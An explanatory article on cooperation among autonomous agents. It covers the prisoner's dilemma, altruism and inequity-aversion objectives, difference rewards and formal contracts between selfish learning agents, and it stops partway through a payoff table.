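# Building cooperative goals into autonomous agents and adding contracts to agents built without them

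## The problem and the two ways of attacking it

Autonomous agents are computer programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person directing each step. When several agents share an environment and each has its own goal, each can gain by acting selfishly, even though they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. One example is villages overfishing a shared lake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with software. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can pick one later and cancel the rest. That suits the user, but if every assistant did it, there would soon be no tables left.

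People who design or deploy agents can attack the problem in two ways. They can build concern for others, or a habit of reciprocity, into the agents. Or they can leave the agents unchanged and add contracts, or similar arrangements, that make it in each agent's interest to cooperate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each then receives a reward, a number that measures how well the outcome meets that agent's own goal. In the table, the agent's reward comes first and its partner's second.

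| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so the agent does not need to guess what its partner will do. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

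With these numbers, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating always loses 1 and gives its partner 2 more. The switch raises their combined payoff by 1, but only the partner benefits.

Welfare is the sum of all agents' rewards, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Hammond and colleagues note that welfare in this sense measures how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, not their wellbeing. It also leaves out everyone outside the game. For example, two sellers whose pricing programs cooperate to keep prices high raise their own welfare at their customers' expense. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure.

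A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. An agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that defects alone raises its payoff from 2 to 3.

When agents interact repeatedly, each can base its choices on what its partner did before. An agent might cooperate until its partner defects and then defect forever. That threat can keep a selfish partner cooperating, provided the partner cares enough about later rounds.

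A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose that after a single round each agent may give up 1 of its own reward to destroy 2 of its partner's, and that both plan to cooperate and to punish a defector. A defector would end up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating, so neither gains by deviating and the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But once a defection has happened, a selfish agent would not punish it, because the punisher loses 1 and gets nothing in return. Theorists exclude such cases by using the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The threat to defect for ever meets this stricter condition, because if both agents are going to defect from now on, neither gains by cooperating alone.

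### Agents that learn

Game theory usually starts from players that work out their best strategy. Many of the agents in this field learn one, by reinforcement learning: an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more. What it learns is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always defect" is a policy, and so is "cooperate nine times in ten". Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the usual aim, which is to maximise the expected value of

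r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, two agents that always cooperate collect 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 each, and two that always defect collect 10 each.

The usual model for several learners is the Markov game, in which agents act over time and their joint actions, possibly along with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the smallest Markov games, with one state and one step. Modeling a shared lake takes more states because next year's fish depend on this year's catch, and defection there is a pattern spread over many actions.

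Learning adds another difficulty, because each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behaviour changes as they learn. In naive multi-agent training, each agent maximises its own reward and ignores that the others are learning too. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating against any partner, at any stage of the partner's learning, so experience pushes both agents towards defecting.

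### Changing the agent or changing what its actions bring

A built-in goal is an objective or disposition that a designer gives an agent, during design or training, so that it takes account of others. It changes the agent's aims or how it learns. An added contract is an agreement between agents that have no cooperative goals. It transfers reward between them according to what they do, which changes the reward each agent gets for its actions without changing the agent itself.

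Both approaches produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, an agent gives its partner's reward the same weight as its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 to this agent and defecting is worth 3. If the partner defects, the values are 3 and 2, so the agent cooperates in either case. In the second, two selfish agents accept a contract under which a lone defector transfers 2 to its partner, leaving the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation dominates even though both agents are still selfish.

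The two approaches fail in different ways. When the caring agent is paired with a selfish one, it gets 0 in every round while its partner gets 3. This is exploitation, which means gaining at the expense of an agent that keeps cooperating. A designer can limit the damage by building in conditional cooperation instead, so that the agent cooperates with others only as long as they cooperate. A contract protects a cooperator only while somebody enforces it. When it lapses, both agents face the original game again, whereas a built-in goal stays with the agent.

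The two approaches also differ in who has to agree. A developer can build a cooperative goal into its own agent without asking the other side. The agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, may still object to an agent that counts a counterparty's gain as its own. A contract needs the consent of every party to it, and a selfish party will consent only if it expects to do at least as well as without one. In the example, both parties go from 1 to 2, so neither has a reason to refuse. A party that does well under the existing arrangement might refuse.

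Building a goal into an agent requires access to its design or training, such as the data or the reward that the learning algorithm maximises. Adding a contract doesn't require access to the agent's internals, but it does require a record of what the agent did and a way to transfer reward. Transferring reward is trivial in a simulation, because the experimenter writes the reward function. Elsewhere it requires money, a deposit or something else that the principals value, and someone with the power to take it from them.

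Contracts are one kind of mechanism, a change to the rules around agents that leaves the agents themselves unchanged. Another is a mediator, a third party to which agents may delegate their decisions and which follows a plan announced in advance. A mediator needs control over the moves delegated to it, but it can work without changing the agents' rewards.

Hammond and colleagues doubt that modifying objectives will help much where private, self-interested developers build agents independently. They still suggest that developers could use training data to make agents less vengeful or less prone to treat every gain for others as a loss. They also observe that many agents will meet others based on the same chatbot. If such encounters turn out to be common, one developer's decision could change how both agents behave in many of them, and built-in goals would look more practical than one would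 expect from the number of separate principals.

### Where the ideas came from

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for a network of processors to distribute work. A node that has a task for others acts as its manager and announces the task to them. The announcement includes a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and become a manager itself. In Smith's example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic. Managers look for sensors spread widely over their area and sensors look for the nearest manager, so each side chooses by its own criteria.

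Although the contract net used commercial terms, it had no payments and no penalty for a contractor that dropped its task. It didn't need them because all the nodes were working on the same problem, which rival firms are not. In 1990 the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm built a system in which software agents for separate freight companies traded delivery jobs, each accepting only deals that benefited its own company. Five years later he and Victor Lesser extended the contract net so that a contractor pays a penalty for backing out.

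Other researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies interacting programs, were working out what it means for one program to owe something to another. In his retrospective essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh recalls that the first attempts reduced such commitments to shared beliefs and intentions. He proposed the social commitment instead, in which a debtor owes a creditor some result if some condition comes true, and both belong to an organisation that stands behind the arrangement. For example, a seller on eBay owes the buyer the goods, and eBay may penalise a seller that does not send them. The debtor violates the commitment if the condition comes true and the result never follows. An observer can establish this without knowing the debtor's beliefs or intentions, so agents built by different people can use social commitments with each other.

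A commitment protocol specifies which messages agents may send and what obligations each message creates, but not which messages an agent should send. In *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, Yolum and Singh (2007) showed how that gap can stall a deal. A merchant promises to send goods if the customer pays, the customer promises to pay if the merchant sends the goods, and both wait. In their example, the price is $10, the customer values the goods at $11, and sending them costs the merchant $9, so a completed sale leaves each $1 better off. But a customer who pays first may lose $10 and a merchant who sends first may lose $9, which gives them the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Yolum and Singh's solution lets the agents concede in steps, each taking on a slightly stronger commitment as the other does the same.

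In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) combined this work with economics, game theory and machine learning in a research agenda for what they called Cooperative AI. They thought machine learning had focused too much on games such as chess, go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. By their rough count, games of pure conflict made up 10 to 15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers.

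The agenda separates two kinds of coordination problem. The "vertical" problem is getting an agent to do what its principal wants, and most work on AI alignment addresses it. The "horizontal" problem is coordinating between principals whose interests differ. Perfect obedience does not solve this second problem, because if the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma are the principals' own, two perfectly obedient agents will both defect.

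Talking does not solve the problem either. Dafoe and colleagues point out that both players already know everything about the game, so better information cannot help them. A conditional commitment would help. If one agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between a payoff of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation to a third party, contracts and trusted hardware among the ways to make such a commitment hold.

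Their agenda also distinguishes improving an individual agent's cooperative skills from the work of a planner, who improves the rules and institutions around a whole population. This distinction is similar, but not identical, to the one between built-in goals and added contracts. The agenda takes agents' fundamental preferences as given, so an agent designed to care about others is at the edge of its scope.

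### Agents that meet strangers

Commercial agents act for different people and meet agents that their makers did not train, whereas in a laboratory one team can train both players. Agents already negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals at scale, according to the trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes a buyer's agent haggling with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle. Before sending its own agents into such bargaining, the AI developer Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

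Often nobody has authority over all the agents involved. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, describes two agents that can both edit the same codebase. They have different principals, neither of whom can give orders to the other's agent. The agents may overwrite each other's work or, worse, produce a merged program that looks plausible but is inconsistent. The same situation arises when relatives' agents plan a joint holiday or competing companies' agents divide up a supply chain.

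Du and colleagues count cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the main challenges of the field, because an agent has to reciprocate with strangers that are like-minded and resist those that try to exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that multi-agent research has shown how to make cooperative outcomes more reliable, but that agents based on language models currently get no training for strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents.

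Recent authors disagree about how to think of such agents. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends treating them as rational players with their own incentives and paying them by performance, because this description will only become more accurate as models improve. That is a prediction about future models, and experiments are needed to show how well the description fits present ones. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent's first duty is to its principal, the person it acts for, so it should cooperate only where both sides gain. Such an agent's promises carry little weight by themselves, because operators can start and shut down agents at will, which leaves an agent with no stable reputation to lose.

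*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) questions whether agents should be treated as separate players at all. Operators can copy, branch and fine-tune agents, so an agent will meet others that resemble it to varying degrees, and it is unclear whether it will draw a strict line between itself and them. Most existing work is about how to design institutions or models that foster cooperation. The paper calls on researchers to distinguish the mechanisms that produce coordinated behaviour, because different mechanisms probably arise from different training and lead to different results. For example, two copies of one model might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to choose as it does, but that reason would no longer apply if one of them played against an agent unlike itself.

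## Goals that include the welfare of others, in theory

A learning agent maximises whatever number its designer chooses, so a designer can build in concern for others by changing that number. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses terms from social psychology to describe this change. The rules of a game fix a "given matrix" of payoffs. A player with preferences about what others receive transforms the given matrix into an "effective matrix" and acts on the new payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the principals still receive 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the agent ranks the outcomes differently.

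Designers have several formulas for including the welfare of others in an agent's goals. Some produce an agent that cooperates with everyone, while others produce one that cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate too.

### Sums and weights

The simplest formula gives every agent the sum of all N agents' rewards:

U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Here the utility U is the number the agent maximises. With two agents, this is the same as the agent giving its partner's reward as much weight as its own, so the agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma.

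A designer can also give the partner's reward a weight w:

U = r_own + w · r_partner

An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w is selfish when w is 0 and maximises the sum of both payoffs when w is 1. If w is negative, the agent benefits from its partner's losses. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w to the agent and defecting is worth 3. When the partner defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w exceeds 1/2, because it lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

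In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a share of total welfare to each player's payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest share at which some outcome with the highest possible welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. For this prisoner's dilemma the level is 1, which means adding all of the total welfare to each agent's payoff. Each agent then counts its own reward twice and its partner's once, which is equivalent to w = 1/2. They also proved that four formulas for altruism in the literature can be converted into one another in this way, so a threshold found with one can be restated in the others.

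Their results for larger groups show that the weight an agent needs depends on the game. If each cooperator pays 1 to give 2 to every other player, two players need a weight of 1/2, but ten need only 1/18, because each act of cooperation helps nine others. Larger groups need a higher weight in a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that a central authority multiplies and shares out equally. If the authority doubles the pot, two players need no concern for each other, since each gets back all that it pays in. Ten players need a weight of 4/9, because most of what each pays in goes to the others.

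In some games, agents that favour themselves even slightly will not reach the best joint outcome, so no weight below 1 is enough. One is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output grows. At the output that maximises the firms' joint profit, a small increase by one firm raises its own profit noticeably but hardly lowers the joint profit, which is flat near its peak. However close w is to 1, a small enough increase is still worthwhile for the firm. Customers benefit from this, since cooperation between these firms is collusion. Apt and Schäfer found that no weight below 1 is enough in their model of the tragedy of the commons either, where users share a limited resource.

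### Penalties for inequality

Another way to change an agent's ranking of outcomes is to penalise unequal ones. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics and adapted it to learning agents. For two agents it is

U = r_own − α · max(r_partner − r_own, 0) − β · max(r_own − r_partner, 0)

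The α term lowers the agent's utility when it has less than its partner, and the β term when it has more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt. In a larger group, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3 − 3β, so an agent with β above 1/3 cooperates. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth −3α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects, whatever the values of α and β. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. An inequity-averse agent does not let a known defector exploit it, but two such agents can still get stuck in mutual defection.

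The equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.5, and the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p − 3(1 − p) and defecting 1.5p + (1 − p), so the agent cooperates only if p is above 8/9. Without the envy term, p above 2/3 would be enough. Envy makes being exploited worse for the agent, so the agent is more reluctant to cooperate with a stranger.

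Envy can also make a threat of punishment credible. In the earlier example, an agent could give up 1 of its own reward to destroy 2 of its partner's, but a selfish agent would never carry out the threat. After a lone defection, the cooperator has 0 and the defector 3, which an envious cooperator values at −3α. If it punishes, it has −1 and the defector 1, which it values at −1 − 2α, so it prefers to punish when α is above 1. A selfish partner that knows this does better to cooperate, since it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Hughes and colleagues expected envy to work indirectly, through punishment, and guilt to work directly, by making defection less attractive.

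Markov games raise a problem of timing, because agents collect rewards at different steps. An agent that has just caught a fish is not necessarily better off than one that caught ten a moment ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The comparison may also help agents learn. The harm from overfishing comes much later, when the fish run out, so a learning agent has trouble connecting it to the overfishing. A penalty for being ahead arrives as soon as the agent takes more than the others. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system".

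### A target angle

Social value orientation is a concept from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle. They calculate the angle of the actual outcome and penalise the agent for missing its target:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = r_own − k · |θ_target − θ|

The constant k sets the size of the penalty. An agent with a target of 0° wants reward only for itself, an agent with a target of 45° wants equal rewards, and an agent with a target of 90° wants all the reward to go to others.

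In the prisoner's dilemma, the angle is 45° when both agents cooperate or both defect, because they receive equal amounts. A lone defector is at 0° and a lone cooperator is at 90°. An agent with a target of 45° therefore behaves much like an inequity-averse one. It cooperates with a cooperator if k is large enough, but always defects against a defector. With a target of 90° and the same k, it cooperates with both.

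Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the same name for a different formula:

U = r_own · cos θ + (average reward of the others) · sin θ

For two agents, dividing by cos θ turns this formula into the weighted sum with w = tan θ. The weight passes 1/2 at about 26.6° and reaches 1 at 45°. An agent set to 45° therefore cooperates with a defector under this formula but defects against one under McKee and colleagues' formula. Describing an agent as "prosocial at 45°" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which formula its designer used.

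The table gives the agent's utility under each objective. The weight w is 0.6, the inequity-averse agent has α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the last column uses a penalty of 1 for every 30° from the target.

| Agent's move, partner's move | Own reward | Shared sum | Weighted sum | Inequity aversion | Target of 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
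| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 3 | 1.8 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the others' rewards also matters in larger groups. Suppose that an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give 2 units to just one of nine others. The others' average reward rises by only 2/9, so under Madhushani and colleagues' formula the agent would help only if its angle were above 77°. If the agent added up the others' rewards instead, it would help at any weight above 1/2.

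Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others with concern for equality in one formula. With equal weight on both agents it reads

U = (½ r_own^ρ + ½ r_partner^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1 the formula gives the average of the two rewards, so an unequal split is as good as an equal one with the same total. (Wei and colleagues place this indifference to inequality at ρ = 0, but under the formula it occurs at ρ = 1.) As ρ falls, the smaller reward counts for more, and when ρ is very negative it is almost all that counts. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with ρ above about 0.63 cooperates even with a defector, while one with a lower ρ defects against it. A designer can therefore choose between unconditional and conditional cooperation by changing ρ. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to the sum of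 future rewards, whereas Hughes and colleagues use fading totals of past rewards.

### Paying agents for what they add

A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. As Du and colleagues explain, if one agent earns the team a reward while another gets in the way, both receive the same reward and neither can tell who was responsible. This is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the team grows. Suppose each of 100 agents adds 1 to the team's total by cooperating, and 99 of them choose at random whether to cooperate. Their choices typically move the total by about 5 from round to round, which hides the 1 that the last agent controls. That agent would need roughly 400 rounds to detect its own effect with reasonable confidence, and more if the others were learning at the same time.

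*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020) describes how a shared reward can produce "lazy agents", which receive more than they contributed and so have no reason to improve. Rewarding each agent only for its own results removes that problem, but then agents become greedy because they have no reason to help each other.

The difference reward is a way between the two. It pays agent i the team's result minus what the result would have been without it:

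Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

Here G is the team's result. In the prisoner's dilemma, if G is the sum of the payoffs and an absent agent counts as one that defects, an agent earns 1 for cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (4 − 3) or defects (3 − 2), and 0 for defecting. In the team of 100, an agent also earns 1 for cooperating, whatever the other 99 do, so it can learn this from a single try.

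The idea goes back to a 1999 paper by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, which introduced a "wonderful life utility". They wanted a reward that was both "factored", meaning that whatever raises an agent's reward also benefits the whole system, and "learnable", meaning that a learning algorithm can easily find out how to raise it. The shared sum is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. An agent's own reward is easier to learn from, but it is not factored in a social dilemma.

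Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, describe what a designer needs to calculate difference rewards. To remove an agent from the calculation, the designer usually replaces its action with a default one, which can be awkward to choose. The designer can avoid choosing a default by comparing the result of the agent's action with the average result of the actions it would normally take. Both methods require the designer to calculate results that never happened, using either the full reward function or a simulator that can replay the situation. Castellini and colleagues also propose training a neural network to estimate these results.

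The calculation is sometimes easier, as in a traffic problem, where a driver affects only the section of road it chooses. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the terms for all the other sections cancel out of the difference, so the designer needs to look at only that section.

Castellini and colleagues proved that, when a team shares one reward, their version of the difference reward changes each agent's policy in the same direction, on average, as the shared reward does, but with less random variation. It therefore teaches the shared goal better, without changing it.

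Difference rewards can misstate how much each agent deserves. If a planner and a worker are both essential to a result worth 1, each gets a difference reward of 1. If two workers duplicate each other, each gets 0, although the team would fail if both were missing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. It gives each agent 1/2 in both examples. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this idea to teams in which a planner directs several worker agents. Its training reward combines each agent's marginal contribution with the accuracy of the final result and a reward for using tools properly.

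All of these methods suit a company training its own team. If rival companies own the agents, nobody may be able to calculate the team's result, let alone what it would have been without one of its members.

### Exploitation and selection

Like the caring agent in the earlier example, any agent with w above 1/2 gets 0 in every round against a selfish partner. It would keep cooperating even if it knew this in advance, because at w = 0.6, for example, it values being exploited at 1.8 and mutual defection at 1.6. Its principal gets 0 per round, where a selfish agent would have brought in 1. An agent that maximises the shared sum or a difference reward is just as vulnerable to exploitation.

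Competition between agents makes this worse. Suppose that a share x of the agents in a market are caring (w above 1/2), that the rest are selfish, and that they meet at random. A caring agent earns 2x on average, while a selfish one earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, which is 1 more whatever the mix. If 90% of agents are caring, a caring agent earns 1.8 and a selfish one 2.8. Users who switch to whichever agent earns more will abandon the caring ones, even though every agent earns only 1 once all of them are selfish. McKee and colleagues likewise note that social preferences may lower a player's own payoff in a single game, but that groups with a mix of preferences can resist bad equilibria.

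The result changes if agents tend to meet their own type. Suppose a share s of each agent's encounters are with its own type and the rest are random. The caring agent then earns 2s − 1 more than the selfish agent, so it does better when s is above 1/2. Hammond and colleagues observe that many agents will meet others based on the same chatbot, which could raise s. But two users of the same chatbot can give their agents different instructions, so a shared model does not guarantee shared goals.

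A conditional cooperator recognises its own type, cooperates with it and defects against everyone else. If x is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, each earns 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. A selfish agent that meets only conditional cooperators and other selfish agents earns 1, so conditional cooperators do better even when they are rare. This advantage depends entirely on recognition, and selfish agents have a strong incentive to pass themselves off as cooperative.

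### Units and fairness

Any formula that adds or compares different agents' rewards requires those rewards to be on the same scale. If a partner's designer multiplies all its rewards by ten, the game stays the same, but an agent that gives those rewards a weight of 0.1 now behaves as if the weight were 1. A partner that reports its own rewards could exploit this by exaggerating them. Apt and Schäfer proved that multiplying every player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change the selfishness level, but their result does not cover rescaling only one player's payoffs.

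Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, propose measuring each agent against its own range, with its worst outcome so far counting as 0 and its best as 1. Agents then compare their positions on this scale. This removes the effect of the multiplied rewards, but it involves a judgement about whose interests matter more. If one agent can win or lose a dollar and the other a house, the method treats the two ranges as equal.

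Demir and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that differ in ability or circumstances. In one of their examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first-time offender serves 1 year and the repeat offender 6. If the repeat offender defects alone, they serve 3 and 5 years, which narrows the gap between them from 5 years to 2. Defecting is better by 1 for a selfish repeat offender, but by 1 + 3α for an inequity-averse one, because the envy penalty, weighted by α, shrinks with the gap. The inequity-aversion term, which a designer added to encourage cooperation, has therefore made defection more tempting. On Demir and colleagues' scale, both prisoners are at 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither has anything to envy.

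They also suggest that agents with more influence over the environment should meet a higher standard of cooperation, much as people with higher incomes pay a larger share in tax, and that agents should rely on feedback from those around them. The usual formulas assume that every agent can see what the others earn, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but unlikely between competitors.

Maximising the sum can also produce outcomes that most people would call unfair. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give the example of a healthy person who could donate a kidney to a stranger. The stranger gains more than the donor loses, so an agent that maximises the sum might demand the donation. They propose adding the logarithms of the rewards:

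U = log r_own + w · log r_partner

A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever a reward doubles, so a gain counts for more when the agent that receives it has little. A split of 9 and 1 has a higher plain sum than a split of 4 and 4, but a lower sum of equally weighted logarithms. Logarithms also solve the problem of the multiplied rewards, because multiplying one agent's rewards by ten only adds a constant to the sum.

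Xu and colleagues' formula is sensitive to where the reward scale starts. It requires rewards above zero, but the lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gets exactly zero. Adding 1 to every payoff fixes this, and mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium once the weight reaches about 0.26. Adding 10 raises that threshold to about 0.44, though neither change alters the original dilemma. With 1 added, mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every weight up to 1.

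Agents with cooperative goals may still disagree about what is fair. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that one agent may see exploitation where another sees a fair outcome, even when both know all the payoffs. He mentions two standard rules for bargaining. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two agents are dividing $20 and one of them can use no more than $10. The Nash solution gives each $10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about $13.33 to the agent that could use it all and $6.67 to the other. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, there is no deal, because their demands add up to $23.33.

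### Loyalty to the principal

Even a well-designed formula may be wrong for an agent that acts for somebody else. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* argues that agents should cooperate only where both sides gain. Its example is a person who gives an agent access to a bank account and does not want it to give the money to charity, however good its intentions, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. On this view, the agent may be generous only if its principal has told it to be.

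One reply is that concern for others can have limits. If an agent measures reward in money, moving $1 from its principal to somebody else lowers its reward by 1 and raises it by w, so it never gives money away when w is below 1. It gives something up only when the other side's gain, multiplied by w, exceeds the principal's loss. At w = 0.1, the gain has to be more than ten times the loss. Baumann argues that even a small weight can secure large joint gains where the agent has to give up little. He compares this with laws, which often forbid the most harmful acts without demanding as much cooperation as possible. But if the agent measured reward by need instead of money, a dollar could be worth more to a charity than to its principal, and the agent might start giving money away again.

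In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the weight w has to exceed 1/2, and an agent with a fixed weight that high can be exploited. Baumann therefore proposes that the agent estimate how much weight its partner gives to others and adopt roughly the same weight itself. Against a pure defector its weight falls to zero, so it does not keep sacrificing its principal's money. Baumann also suggests adding a little to the estimate, to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. If two agents start at 0.4 and each sets its weight 0.05 above the other's at every step, their weights exceed 1/2 after three steps and they begin to cooperate.

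The calculation assumes that each agent can read the other's weight, which Baumann considers very difficult in general. An agent can infer the weight from its partner's actions or from its own rewards, but it may mistake cooperation for defection if it misunderstands the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a move shows at most whether a weight is above or below 1/2, so two agents with weights of 0.4 would see only defection. Baumann proposed the method without testing it. Other researchers have since looked for training rules that lead agents to reciprocate.

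Limits and conditions resolve most of the problem in the banking example, but some disagreement remains about small sacrifices. An agent with w = 0.1 would spend $1 of its principal's money to save a stranger $20, even with no prospect of return. A strictly loyal agent would refuse. Some principals would be happy with the first agent and others would feel cheated, which is a reason to let the principal set the weight.

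Two loyal agents, which cooperate only for mutual gain, will both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, as perfectly obedient agents would, even though both principals would gain from mutual cooperation. The agents still need something that binds them to cooperate, such as a contract.

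## Contracts between selfish agents, in theory

Formal contracting is a way to bind selfish learning agents to cooperate. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) adapted it from economics in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments of reward between the agents. The other agents, the responders, each accept or veto it. If all accept, the contract binds everyone for the whole game. If any responder vetoes it, the agents play the original game.

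For each state s and joint action a, the contract fixes an amount θᵢ(s, a) that agent i receives, or pays if the amount is negative. Agent i's reward becomes

rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where θ₁(s, a) + … + θ_N(s, a) = 0

The payments are zero-sum, so whatever one agent pays, others receive. A contract therefore does not change the welfare of any given outcome and can raise welfare only by changing what the agents do. Payments may also depend on the state. At a shared lake, for example, a contract could fine large catches when fish are scarce and allow them when fish are plentiful.

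### A fine in the prisoner's dilemma

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other player. In the running example, the payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, each pays the other 1.5, so the fines cancel out. Cooperating earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever its partner does, so cooperation is now the dominant strategy.

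Any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant, because a fine of f turns the gain of 1 from defecting into 1 − f. Two cooperating agents never pay the fine, so their payoffs are the same whether it is 1.5 or 100.

### Why every equilibrium is optimal

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that the same approach works beyond this game. In a Markov game whose state all agents can observe, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from and the contract can penalise whoever deviates. This is stronger than proving that a good equilibrium exists, because it also rules out bad ones.

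The proof starts with what happens after a veto. The agents play the original game, and agent j gets some payoff vⱼ. Policies in a Markov game depend on the current state, and every veto leads to the same starting state, so vⱼ does not depend on which contract the agents rejected. A responder will accept a contract only if it expects to get at least vⱼ. If W* is the highest welfare the game allows, the proposer can get at most

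W* − (the sum of vⱼ over all responders)

In the prisoner's dilemma, that is 4 − 1 = 3.

The next step is to find a contract that reaches this limit. The proposer picks a plan of play that produces W* and sets a fee for each responder that leaves it with exactly vⱼ. If the plan would cost a responder more than it gains, the fee is negative, and the responder receives compensation. The contract also fines anyone who departs from the plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the responder pays a fee of 1 whatever happens, and the fine of 1.5 still applies. The proposer's payoff comes first:

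| | Responder cooperates | Responder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer cooperates** | 3, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
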